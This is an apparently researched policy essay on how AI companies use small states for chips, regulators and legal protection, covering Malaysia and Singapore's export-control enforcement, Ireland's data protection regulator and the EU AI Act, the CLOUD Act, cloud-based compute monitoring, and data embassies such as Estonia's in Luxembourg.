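Data centres have become too important to Malaysia for its government to question their customers lightly. Teoh puts their share of all approved investment at 43.9 per cent in the first half of 2026, up from 0.4 per cent in 2021. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing attracted 123.5 billion ringgit, roughly $30 billion, in the first nine months of the year. Because Malaysia depends so heavily on data centres and does not require them to identify their users, it is a natural arbitrage site, even if its government never sought to make it one.

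Singapore's enforcement is more active but slow. More than a year and a half after the first charges, prosecutors are still adding defendants. The six other people under investigation over Megaspeed have all been outside Singapore since the investigation began. By the time a court reaches a verdict, the buyer of a diverted chip may have used it for half its useful life.

American officials may also be right that business will move if only one hub tightens its rules. Singapore's police were investigating servers that had already left for Malaysia, and Malaysia's new permits would not have stopped a company from sending later shipments through another country. Campaigns against tax havens faced the same problem, because business could move to whichever havens remained.

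### The case that they make the controls enforceable

The United States needs the local government's help to search a warehouse in Johor or question a company director in Singapore, though it can punish an American exporter itself. For years the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia. Its inspection of Megaspeed in June 2025 was voluntary, whereas Singapore's police could interview the chief executive and take her passport. Malaysian customs officers have the records that would show whether the servers left the country, and they can stop the next shipment at the border.

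Some of the delay came from the American side. Singapore's police needed information from Supermicro to compare with what buyers had declared. The Ministry of Home Affairs says that the company's cooperation was limited, and that Singapore asked American authorities for help in July 2025 and several more times from September, with little result. The ministry was defending its own record, but it should be possible to check its account because it gave dates and named the agencies it had asked. CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026) reports that on 17 November 2026 the two governments agreed to work on arrangements for continued access to American technology. An agreement that also sped up the exchange of company records would probably help investigators more than another blacklist.

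The American government has strong leverage to make countries cooperate. BIS has threatened those that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and further licence requirements, Stan reports. Investors reacted before the November rule appeared. Shares in YTL Power, whose data centres host Nvidia chips, fell by an eighth in a week, and bankers told Teoh they had paused about half of the financing for planned Malaysian data centres. Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, expects the controls to reduce demand for AI computing across the region.

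### Which case is stronger

The evidence so far supports both views, because it concerns different activities. Chips could be smuggled through Singapore and Malaysia, but the United States could do little about it without the two governments' help. For rented chips, the largest gap was in American law. Neither Singapore nor Malaysia was obliged to stop a business that BIS had twice placed outside its controls, and a Malaysian ban would have sent customers to Thailand or Indonesia.

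The November rule applies to data centres in every country, so moving from Johor to Bangkok does not help a Chinese customer if the supplier needs the same licence for both. A data centre could still use Chinese chips, which American rules restrict less effectively, but China does not yet make enough good ones for its own developers.

How well the rule works will depend on whether exporters and officials can find out who is using the chips. A supplier needs a licence only if it knows about the Chinese customer, and operators in Malaysia do not have to disclose such customers. A Malaysian monitoring law could therefore help enforcement more than the 2025 permits, which apply only to chips leaving the country.

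Such a law could also help a safety regime find large training runs, as G42's monitoring system could in the UAE. But the proposal came from a dispute over Chinese access, and neither Malaysia nor Singapore has proposed asking developers how they test their models.

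## Choosing a regulator: Ireland and the reach of European law

Companies that go to Malaysia for chips or Abu Dhabi for power depend on what is physically there. A company can also go to a small country for its regulator, and may need little more than an office where managers make decisions. Ireland is the main example. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all serve Europeans through Irish subsidiaries, which makes an Irish authority their lead regulator across the EU under its data protection law. The EU's AI Act, which contains Europe's safety rules for frontier models, gives companies much less choice of regulator.

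### How a head office decides who regulates

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, governs what organisations may do with information about people. Under its one-stop-shop rule, a company that operates in several member states deals mainly with one lead authority, the data protection regulator of the country where it has its "main establishment". This is usually its central administration in the EU or the office that decides how it uses personal data.

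If someone in Berlin complains about Facebook, the Berlin authority passes the complaint to Dublin. The Irish regulator investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the Irish regulator rejects a reasoned objection, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute by a binding vote.

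OpenAI's experience shows how the arrangement benefits a company. In March 2023 Italy's regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in the country for about a month. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, so every national authority could act against it. It opened an office in Dublin later that year, and in February 2024 its Irish subsidiary took responsibility for European users' data. An Italian complaint about ChatGPT now normally goes to the Irish regulator, although the Italian authority can still impose urgent measures in Italy for up to three months. OpenAI had other reasons to want a European office, so the move is weak evidence that it chose Ireland for its regulator.

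A small country has a particular reason to be lenient as lead regulator. Ireland has about 1.2 per cent of the EU's population. If a company's misuse of data costs Europeans €1 billion, spread evenly, the Irish bear about €12 million of it, while Ireland keeps the jobs and corporate tax the company brings. Ireland also has some incentive to be strict, because fines go to its treasury even when nearly all the victims live elsewhere.

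### The Irish regulator's record

Most of the figures below come from the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the Irish regulator.

| | |
|---|---|
| Cross-border complaints received since May 2018 | 2,189 |
| Of these, complaints for which Ireland is the lead | 1,927 |
| Of those, concluded by the end of 2025 | 1,519 |
| Inquiries open at the end of 2025 | 87, including 53 cross-border |
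| Fines issued since May 2018 | €4.04 billion |
| Fines issued in 2025 | €530.8 million |
| Fines collected in 2025 | €125,000 |

The DPC does punish companies. National authorities across Europe issued €1.15 billion in fines in 2025, according to MLex's *Watchdogs issued €1.15bn in fines in 2025*, so Ireland accounted for 46 per cent of that. But almost all of the Irish figure was one €530 million penalty against TikTok. The year before, the DPC imposed €652 million in fines, and LinkedIn and Meta accounted for 87 per cent of that (Irish Legal News' *Data Protection Commission imposed €652m in fines last year*, 2025).

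Ireland's Data Protection Commission cannot collect a fine until an Irish court confirms it, and a company that appeals does not pay while the appeal is pending. The only fine the commission collected in 2025 came from a public education board in Dublin.

Large cases take years. The DPC opened its inquiry into TikTok's transfers of data to China in September 2021 and decided it in April 2025. A 2018 complaint about LinkedIn's advertising led to a decision in October 2024. The queue is also growing. In 2025 the DPC received 315 valid cross-border complaints as lead authority and concluded 208. It settled 163 of the 208 amicably, which may satisfy the complainant but does not establish whether the company's practice was lawful. The DPC has 295 staff and a budget of €29 million, about an eighteenth of the fine it imposed on TikTok.

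The other authorities have often thought Irish drafts too mild. Between 2020 and 2023 the EDPB issued nine binding decisions under its ordinary dispute procedure, and eight of them concerned Irish drafts. Some of the changes were large:

| Case | Irish draft | Final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, late report of a data breach (2020) | €135,000 to €275,000 | €450,000 |
| WhatsApp, information given to users (2021) | €30 million to €50 million | €225 million |
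| Facebook, legal basis for advertising (2022) | €28 million to €36 million | €210 million |
| Meta, transfers of data to the United States (2023) | No fine | €1.2 billion |

In the Facebook case, the DPC and the EDPB disagreed about the law as well as the size of the fine. The DPC had accepted Meta's argument that its contract with users allowed it to use their data for personalised advertising, but the EDPB rejected that argument.

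The EDPB also told the DPC to open new investigations into how Meta's services handled sensitive data. The DPC went to court, arguing that the board could correct its conclusions but not order it to investigate further. The EU's General Court ruled against it in January 2025. If a company chooses Ireland for its regulator, the DPC therefore leads any investigation, but the other European authorities can expand the investigation and increase the fine.

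### The criticism and the reply

Campaigners such as the Irish Council for Civil Liberties have long argued that the DPC is slow and too close to the companies it supervises. The complaint resurfaced in 2025 because the government chose Niamh Sweeney, who had worked on public policy for Facebook and WhatsApp, as a third commissioner. According to Wade, United Nations experts warned in November 2026 that regulators "must be able to take decisions without undue influence".

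The Data Protection Commission (DPC) responds that fines are only part of its work. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process in which companies show the regulator their plans before launch, so that it can ask for changes while the product is still easy to alter. When it announced the findings, the DPC (2026) said it had handled about 180 AI products and services this way between 2021 and 2025. Most cases ended in recommendations, and the DPC says it intervenes urgently when companies do not reduce the risks enough.

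Early supervision probably achieves things that a fine five years later cannot. But outsiders can hardly judge how much, because the process seldom produces a public decision. Early supervision also depends on companies telling the truth. Throughout the China inquiry, TikTok told the DPC that it did not store Europeans' data on Chinese servers. In April 2025 it admitted that it had stored some there. The DPC has since opened a second inquiry.

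### What it did about AI training

The DPC's most direct effect on AI has been to delay or narrow the use of Europeans' posts and messages as training data.

In June 2024 Meta paused its plan to train its language models on public posts by European adults on Facebook and Instagram, after Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked it to. Meta began the training about eleven months later, with clearer notices, a simpler objection form, more time to object, and filters to remove personal details. A German consumer group failed to stop the training in court.

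In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) went to the High Court over X's use of European posts to train its Grok models, and X agreed not to use posts collected that summer. The DPC opened a formal inquiry in April 2025 and was still gathering information at the end of the year. In November 2026 X also paused training on information that its agent, Grok Bot, had collected about other people (EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, 2026).

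LinkedIn told the DPC in March 2025 that it planned to start training on European members' data that November. After the DPC objected, LinkedIn used less data from a shorter period, added protections for under-18s and filtered out sensitive material such as trade union discussions.

The widest concession came on 4 December 2026. Several companies had planned to train models on private emails and messages that their AI agents could read. According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), they have committed not to do so. The DPC does not name the companies and has not yet shown how it will check that they comply.

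The DPC says it has not approved Meta's or LinkedIn's AI training. Both companies must report on how well their safeguards work, and the DPC can still act against them. They can proceed with training but lack legal certainty, so Ireland offers them less than a haven would.

None of this did much to reduce the risk of cyberattacks or a loss of human control. Meta could train a frontier model without any posts from European users. The DPC came closest to examining a frontier system's behaviour in 2025, when it asked OpenAI to demonstrate ChatGPT Agent, which can browse websites and make bookings for a user. DPC staff looked at the back-end and the guardrails, but the changes they obtained were to the information that users receive. Data protection law gives the regulator a reason to ask what an agent can read, but much less reason to ask whether the underlying model could help someone build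 a weapon.

### The AI Act goes by the market

The AI Act regulates access to the EU market, so its duties on general-purpose models apply wherever a provider trains them. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it for regulators to deal with.

The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must then meet the Act's duties on severe risks and serious incidents and protect the model's weights. Only the European Commission enforces these duties, through its AI Office, and it has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

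| | GDPR | AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Main supervisor | Authority in the country of the main establishment | European Commission |
| Effect of moving the European head office from Paris to Dublin | A new lead authority | None |
| Role of the other national authorities | They can object to draft decisions | They can ask the Commission to act |
| Maximum fine | €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | €15 million or 3 per cent, whichever is higher |

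The most important AI developers cannot choose a national regulator for their safety duties. Ireland cannot offer OpenAI a lighter reading of those duties, because Irish officials do not enforce them. National authorities do supervise many AI products built on the developers' models, such as tools for hiring or credit scoring, but an authority in Spain can act on a product sold there without waiting for Irish regulators.

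Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025) offer a theory in *AI regulation* that fits both laws. They argue that governments have to trade the risk of regulatory arbitrage against the risk of fragmentation, where companies face different rules in each country. The one-stop shop spared companies from answering to dozens of authorities but let them influence which one they got. Supervision by the Commission avoids both problems inside the EU, but member states had to give up control to get it. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold expect clubs of countries with similar interests to harmonise their rules, and conflicts of interest to pull the wider world towards isolation. The EU is an unusually strong club with its own courts, so a looser group would find its arrangement much harder to copy.

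Central supervision removes the pressure that companies can put on a small host state, but it exposes the Commission to pressure from large states. The US government has repeatedly threatened tariffs over European digital rules, so a company unhappy with its regulator may gain by lobbying in Washington, even though it no longer gains by moving to Dublin.

### What the Act still misses

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) looks for ways companies could obey the letter of the AI Act while defeating its purpose. It sorts these by whether a company escapes the Act altogether, claims an exemption, or gets its product into a less regulated category. Chrysler did the last of these with a 2001 car, which it designed to count as a light truck under American environmental rules.

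Few of these methods require a company to move. It could describe commercial work as scientific research, which the Act exempts, or release a model openly to avoid some of the paperwork. Open release does not help much at the frontier, because providers of open models that pose systemic risk keep their main duties.

The larger gap, which any market-access rule leaves, is models that never reach the market. The Act's duties would generally not apply to a model that a developer kept for its own research or sold everywhere except Europe, even though a foreign buyer could use a model sold abroad to attack a European hospital. Only the developer's home state or the state hosting the chips could then act.

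Yew and her co-authors say there is so far little evidence that companies avoid the Act in practice. Their list shows where to look for avoidance, but most of the support for it comes from other industries.

### Did Ireland opt out?

The AI Act's rules for frontier developers apply in Ireland exactly as they do in France. The mistaken claim that Ireland opted out of the Act comes from Protocol 21 to the EU treaties, which lets Ireland stay outside some EU law on policing and criminal justice.

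The Act's 40th recital lists the provisions that do not bind Ireland to the extent that they concern those fields:

- the ban on sorting people by sensitive characteristics from biometric data, as far as it concerns police and judicial cooperation;
- the ban on predicting whether a person will commit a crime purely from profiling or personality traits;
- the limits on police use of live facial recognition and similar systems in public places;
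- the conditions for using such systems on recorded footage to find a suspect.

These matter a good deal for civil liberties, but they concern what Irish police may do and give a company no reason to train or sell a frontier model from Dublin. Denmark has a similar position under a different protocol.

### Ireland in the chair

Ireland can still influence European rules before they become law. Its presidency of the EU Council, which began in July 2026, lets it chair the member states' negotiations and draft the compromises. The presidency gives Ireland no extra vote, and most laws need the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. A country of Ireland's size therefore has far more influence from drafting compromises than from voting.

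At the start of Ireland's term as chair, more than 70 academics called on it to withdraw from negotiations on certain digital laws because they doubted its impartiality. Ireland has continued to chair the negotiations, and two of the laws affect AI.

The first is the Cloud and AI Development Act, the Commission's proposed law to speed up the building of data centres. The Commission also wants the act to make Europe less dependent on American cloud companies, so it would define which suppliers count as "sovereign". Wade, who opposes the planned expansion, writes that Ireland's draft makes it easier for the American companies to qualify, as their lobbyists had asked. The practical argument for a looser definition is that American companies run most of Europe's cloud services, so a strict one could leave public bodies with more expensive or weaker alternatives. But Ireland would have an interest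 in the looser definition even if that argument were poor, because it hosts those companies' European headquarters.

The second is the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends several digital laws, including the GDPR. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have stated in the GDPR that companies may rely on their "legitimate interests" to train AI on personal data, a legal ground that regulators already accept under conditions. The Council agreed its position in October 2026, with 24 of the 27 governments in favour. Campaigners say the changes give companies more scope to train on people's data.

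The Irish government and several other member states have argued for years that digital rules should be simpler because complexity holds back European companies. The vote gives this some support, since Ireland could have tilted the draft but could not have made 23 other governments agree to it. The proposal also came from the Commission. The academics' objection is stronger for the cloud law, where much depends on the wording of a definition that the governments have yet to settle. If they have not agreed by the end of December, Lithuania will chair the remaining talks.

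Neither file is mainly about the AI Act's duties to assess and reduce severe risks. Ireland's presidency is evidence that a small state can help to loosen rules on data and cloud services, but it is little evidence of whether the same state would try to loosen rules on frontier safety.

### Do AI companies leave?

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the draft AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave, and by September it had announced its Dublin office. Meta had given a similar warning in February 2022, telling investors that it would probably have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Europe if it lost the legal right to send data to the United States. The DPC ordered Meta to stop the transfers in May 2023. Meta stayed, but its warning was never tested, because a new EU-US agreement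 made the transfers lawful again before the order took effect.

Such threats are hard to believe because a developer could lose far more by leaving than by complying. Suppose a developer has revenue of €10 billion a year, a fifth of it from the EU, and keeps 30 per cent of its European revenue as profit. Leaving would cost it €600 million a year. Yew and her co-authors cite estimates that compliance with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems. A hundred times that would be €40 million, a fifteenth of the lost profit. The largest fine the developer could face, €300 million, would be half the lost profit.

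Late launches are much better documented than departures.

| Product | First launch | Launch in the EU | Delay | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months | Data protection |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | Competition law |

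The AI Act was not the main cause of any of these delays, and none of them moved any training out of Europe. European users waited for products that the companies had mostly developed in the United States. A late launch can be useful to a safety regulator because it shows that a company values the market enough to wait and answer questions.

An enforcement order can also push a company to move work, though not always towards laxer rules. In 2025 the DPC told TikTok to suspend its data transfers to China unless it brought them into line with European law within six months. TikTok argued that compliance would force it to relocate thousands of staff and spend billions of dollars. The High Court suspended the order while TikTok appeals, which gave the company more time without having to move anyone. By June 2026 the DPC was reconsidering the ban after a court ruling, according to The Irish Times'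 *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026).

There is no documented case of a frontier developer moving a training run to another country to escape a safety rule. This is only weak evidence that safety rules don't affect where developers train, because most frontier training has always taken place in the United States and safety rules have been light everywhere, so developers have had little to escape. A company choosing a site for the first time also leaves no trace of the countries it ruled out.

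Copyright is a better test, because the rules differ more and depend on where the copying happens. In 2025 the picture agency Getty Images dropped its main claim in London over the training of Stability AI's image model, because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. Singapore has gone further than most countries to attract AI training. Since 2021 its law has allowed companies to copy works for computer analysis if they have lawful access to them, and a contract cannot remove that right. Yet no leading developer is known to have moved its training to Singapore for this reason. The AI Act is also meant to remove the advantage, by requiring anyone who sells a general-purpose model in Europe to have a policy for respecting European copyright, wherever the training took place.

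### The case that rules drive away less than companies say

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) disputes that safety rules heavily burden a country's AI industry, but companies say they do. OpenAI told the British government in 2025 that firms decide where to train partly on "regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance". In a survey by the industry group Tech Nation, 43 per cent of British founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad.

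Abiri replies that well-designed rules can speed companies up. He points to Britain's "sandbox" for financial firms, which lets them bring new products to market under a regulator's supervision. It cut the average time to authorisation by 40 per cent, and firms that took part raised about 15 per cent more money. He also cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who blames Europe's lag in technology mainly on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy law and restrictive immigration policy. He notes that China's compulsory security assessments delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months, but most later models passed within weeks.

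The evidence is uneven. A sandbox helps firms navigate existing rules, which doesn't show that more rules help. One survey that Abiri presents as early evidence on AI regulation asked investors about digital assets such as cryptocurrency. The point about capital markets is more convincing, and it fits how companies choose data centre sites, where the speed of a power connection matters far more than anything in the AI Act.

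Abiri concedes that badly designed rules can do harm and cites Britain, where ministers delayed a planned AI law in 2025, partly because they feared strict rules would scare off investment. A threat to leave can therefore weaken a rule even if the company would never have gone, and this may matter more than any actual relocation. Ireland is especially exposed to such threats because a few American companies pay a large share of its corporate tax. The Commission has less to fear from any one company, since a developer that moved from Dublin to Paris would still be selling into the same market.

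## Whose law applies inside a data centre

The AI Act applies to any model sold in Europe, wherever its developer trained it. But training takes place in a particular building, and several governments may have authority over what happens there. Suppose a French developer trains a model on chips it rents from an American cloud company in Bahrain. Bahrain has territorial jurisdiction over the building. The United States has nationality jurisdiction over the cloud company, and France has it over the developer.

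| Government | What it can do | What it cannot easily do |
|---|---|---|
| Bahrain (host) | Search the building, seize the machines, cut the power | Read encrypted data if the keys are abroad |
| United States (operator's home) | Order the cloud company to hand over records or disconnect the developer | Send investigators into the building without Bahrain's consent |
| France (customer's home) | Order the developer to stop the training, report on it or delete the model | Enforce an order against the American company in Bahrain |

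These powers can conflict. If the US government orders the cloud company to disconnect the developer and Bahrain forbids it, the company must break one country's law. It would probably obey the United States, where it has its executives, most of its assets and far more customers. It could also carry out the American order from Seattle, because its engineers manage the machines remotely. Bahrain could then seize the chips, but might struggle to run them without the company's software.

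### The emails in Dublin

The best-known dispute of this kind concerned a Microsoft customer's emails, which the company stored in Dublin. In December 2013 an American judge issued a warrant for them in a drug investigation. Microsoft refused to hand them over, arguing that an American warrant had no force in Ireland. An appeals court agreed in 2016. The Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* then asked the Supreme Court whether an American provider must comply with such a warrant "even if the provider has decided to store that material abroad". The department argued that Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails from the United States, so nobody would have to search anything in Ireland. The Irish government told the court that it would consider a request under the two countries' legal assistance treaty.

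Congress settled the question before the court could, by passing the CLOUD Act in March 2018. The section it added to the U.S. Code, *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records* (2021), requires providers to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data are inside or outside the United States. American investigators therefore no longer need Irish help to obtain emails that Microsoft stores in Dublin.

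A provider can ask an American court to cancel an order that would make it break another country's law. The CLOUD Act gives it a specific right to do so only if that country has a data-sharing agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia were the first to sign such agreements. For other countries, the provider has to rely on older and less certain rules about respect for foreign law.

The CLOUD Act would be of limited use to an AI safety regulator. It covers the disclosure of data, so it gives nobody the power to stop a training run. Investigators also generally need a warrant to read a customer's stored data. A warrant requires evidence of a crime, and careless training is not in itself a federal crime. The US government would need to use a different law to halt the French developer's work in Bahrain. It could probably use its export controls, as it did in June 2026 to make Anthropic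 cut off foreign users.

### How much foreign computing American companies run

American nationality jurisdiction matters more if American companies run a large share of the world's data centres. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) estimated that share outside the United States in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* In mid-2024 they searched for projects in 193 countries using the AI search tool Perplexity, then tried Google and industry databases where it found nothing clear. They checked the results by hand and recorded who ran each project, what it cost and whether it was for AI. They identified 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion in total. At Bernstein's recent prices, that would pay for nine or ten one-gigawatt AI sites.

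| Operator | All projects | Investment value | AI projects | AI investment value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| From the host country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| From another country | 12% | almost 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects but almost half of the total by value, because theirs were much larger. To estimate how much of the world's computing the US government could reach, Richardson and colleagues took an outside estimate that 54 per cent of capacity was in the United States and added the American-run share of the rest:

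0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76, or 76 per cent

Using the AI figure of 56 per cent instead of 48 gives 80 per cent. Epoch AI's more recent estimate puts 72 per cent of AI compute in the United States and 18 per cent outside both the United States and China. If American companies run 56 per cent of that 18 per cent, the US government could reach about 82 per cent of AI compute.

These figures are rough. They use investment as a proxy for computing capacity, although a dollar buys more construction in some countries than in others. They also count every project with an unknown operator as non-American, which probably makes the American share too low. Among projects with a known operator, American companies account for about 75 per cent of the value. China publishes little about its data centres, and leaving out Chinese projects makes the American share too high. The search may also have favoured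 American companies, because the standard question asked about "sovereign compute projects" and partnerships with large companies.

The data also end in the third quarter of 2024, before the largest Gulf projects. Adding the $30 billion first phase of Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate, would raise the American share of investment from 48 to 52 per cent. The United States has since further favoured American operators by exempting companies with US headquarters from the new chip licence requirements for Singapore and its neighbours, and by pressing G42 to become American.

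A government that builds a data centre to control its own computing may therefore get less control than it expects. But Richardson and colleagues caution that a legal claim alone does not give a government control, which also depends on whether the company cooperates and whether that government can enforce its orders. They expect the United States would usually have to negotiate with the host.

### Cloud companies as enforcers

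If American companies run so many foreign data centres, the US government could ask them to enforce AI rules there. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies that provide computing protect models from theft, keep records of who uses large amounts of compute, verify what those customers tell regulators, and cut off customers that break the rules. Governments already give airlines and banks similar duties. Airlines, for example, check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them.

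A cloud company can do part of this with information it already has. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 90 days and runs them at 40 per cent of their rated 16-bit speed. The total is:

10,000 chips × 3.96 × 10¹⁴ operations a second × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations

This is three times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, but below California's. The cloud company knows the first and last numbers from its bills and can estimate the middle one from how heavily the chips are used. The pattern of traffic between chips helps distinguish training from inference. But without access to the customer's code and data, the company cannot see what data the customer used or whether the customer tested the model for dangerous abilities. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", which protects data while a chip is processing them, will eventually let customers prove such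 things without revealing anything else.

Customers could try to evade the count by renting from several companies. If the customer above split its work equally among three, each company would record about 10²⁵ operations, barely enough to reach the European threshold. Splitting a single training run this way is technically difficult, but it is easier to do the main training with one company and the later stages with another. Regulators would therefore need to combine the companies' records.

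A harder problem is that frontier developers often run their own data centres or have close ties to the companies that do. Google trains its models on its own chips. Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic and Microsoft in OpenAI, so each would damage its own investment by cutting off the developer. Heim and colleagues want the duties to cover computing that a company provides to itself, but the company would then be reporting on its own work, so a regulator would have to check its records independently.

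Under the proposal, the US government would require American cloud companies to apply the same checks in Dublin, Johor and Abu Dhabi, much as FATCA requires foreign banks to report their American customers. A host country could outlaw the reporting, but it would risk losing the company. Customers could still switch to a cloud company from another country, which is why Heim and colleagues think the scheme needs wide international adoption. Foreign governments might also stop buying from American companies that report on their customers to Washington.

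Cloud companies have little to enforce for now. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for them to identify foreign customers and report those training very capable models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, before the detailed rules were final. The export rule of November 2026 gives operators a reason to check where their large customers have their headquarters, but not how those customers test their models. A small state could require record-keeping on its own territory without waiting for the United States. It would learn only about training in its own data centres, and it might lose some customers to a neighbour with no such requirement.

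### States that sell exemption from their own law

Some hosts give up part of their territorial jurisdiction to attract foreign data. Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg was the first important example. Cyberattacks in 2007 had disrupted Estonia's banks, newspapers and government websites, and the government wanted copies of essential records that would survive an attack or an invasion. A commercial cloud could have stored them, but Luxembourg offered space in a state data centre "along with immunity", as a Luxembourg official told Euronews (2019).

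The *Agreement between the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Republic of Estonia* (Chambre des Députés, 2017) lets Estonia host its data and information systems on premises in Luxembourg. Luxembourg's police and courts may not enter the premises without Estonia's approval, except in a fire or similar emergency. They may not search or seize the equipment or the data, and Estonia may encrypt its communications. In return, Estonia may use the premises only for this hosting.

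Despite its name, the site is not an embassy. According to Luxembourg's explanatory memorandum, the Vienna Convention on diplomatic relations does not apply to it and its staff have no personal immunity. Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026) summarises a paper by the legal scholar Mando Rachovitsa, who treats the arrangement as a special regime created by the two countries and examines what other countries must do to respect it. The treaty binds only Estonia and Luxembourg, so it would not stop an American court from giving orders to an American company that helped run the servers.

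Bahrain offers something similar to private customers. The Kingdom of Bahrain's *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* (2018) gives the courts and authorities of a foreign customer's home country exclusive jurisdiction over the customer's content. Content includes any "computational results" that the customer derives from the service, which would probably cover the weights of a model it had trained there. If France were on Bahrain's list of approved countries, a French court could order the cloud company to preserve the French developer's weights, and a Bahraini judge or the attorney general would enforce the order once it was final. But the cloud company in the example is American, so it would still have to obey an order under the CLOUD Act, even though Bahraini law treats French jurisdiction as exclusive.

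Saudi Arabia, a larger country, proposed a more elaborate version in April 2025. Its draft Global AI Hub Law sets out three types of "hub", each a data centre or a separate part of one, as Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* describes:

| Arrangement | Who can use it | What the host gives up | Time before protection ends |
|---|---|---|---|
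| Estonia's site in Luxembourg | The Estonian government | Power to search or seize the premises, equipment and data | 24 months |
| Bahrain's 2018 law | Customers from approved countries | Jurisdiction over their content | 120 days |
| Saudi private hub (draft) | A foreign government | Powers over the site, as agreed by treaty | At least 120 days |
| Saudi extended hub (draft) | An operator whose compliance a foreign government guarantees | Application of Saudi law to the hosted data and services, as agreed by treaty | At least 120 days |
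| Saudi virtual hub (draft) | Foreign customers of a local provider | Jurisdiction over their content, with exceptions | At least 120 days |

The main exception for virtual hubs is broad. Saudi authorities could act if they reasonably considered that hosting or processing the content could harm the kingdom or any other state. The Council of Ministers could also end any of the arrangements to protect national security. A customer could copy its weights to another country well within 120 days, but would probably struggle to find another large cluster of chips in that time.

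The Saudi proposal has not come into force and would not regulate AI models, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies* still called it a draft in August 2026. According to O'Connell's *KSA* (2025), the draft mentions AI specifically only in its title.

One purpose of the law may have been to obtain American chips. Analysts told Computer Weekly that foreign computers with embassy status might qualify for chips that the United States would not otherwise send to Saudi Arabia. Nvidia then announced a sale of 18,000 chips to a Saudi state company in May 2025, before the law had passed, so that sale evidently did not require the exemption. Internet Policy Review calls Saudi Arabia and Bahrain "sovereignty-sellers" and argues that their customers will still depend on American chips, software and cloud companies.

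### HavenCo, a data haven without a state

In 2000, the American founders of HavenCo moved to a wartime anti-aircraft fort seven miles off the British coast because they wanted to put servers beyond the reach of every government. Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, had occupied the fort in the 1960s and declared it the Principality of Sealand.

No government has recognised Sealand. Its supporters argue that some have done so by accident, for example by stamping its passports or sending a diplomat when Sealand held a hostage in 1978. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sealand and HavenCo Part IV* calls this "gotcha" recognition and points out that the governments generally deny intending it. Britain extended its territorial waters from three to twelve nautical miles in 1987, which put the fort inside them. Britain never needed to raid HavenCo, which had few customers, mostly online casinos,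 and depended on the mainland for its internet connection.

*Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann 2012) argues that HavenCo failed because it had too little law. It needed Sealand to protect it from other governments, but had no independent court to protect it from Sealand. The founders understood the general danger, since worries about legal security had helped persuade them to leave Anguilla. But they fell out with the Bates family, who ruled Sealand and took over the business within a few years. HavenCo went offline in 2008. Its history fits Dharmapala and Hines's finding that havens tend to be well governed.

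### Iceland's attempt to shelter publishers

Iceland had the courts and stable government that Sealand lacked. After its banks collapsed in 2008, an injunction stopped the national broadcaster from reporting on leaked documents about one of them, Kaupthing, which were already on WikiLeaks. Activists and members of parliament responded with the Icelandic Modern Media Initiative, a plan to combine the best foreign laws on free expression. It would protect journalists' sources, whistleblowers and internet hosts, and make foreign libel judgments harder to enforce in Iceland. Its backers hoped foreign publishers would move their servers, and perhaps their offices, to Reykjavik.

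Parliament approved the plan without opposition in June 2010, but only as a resolution telling the government to prepare the laws. The laws took far longer than the campaigners had hoped. Parliament strengthened protection for sources in 2011, then passed a new freedom of information law in 2012 and a whistleblower law in 2020, while other parts of the plan stalled. Iceland could not design its own system from scratch because it belongs to the European Economic Area and has to adopt EU rules on data protection and online services.

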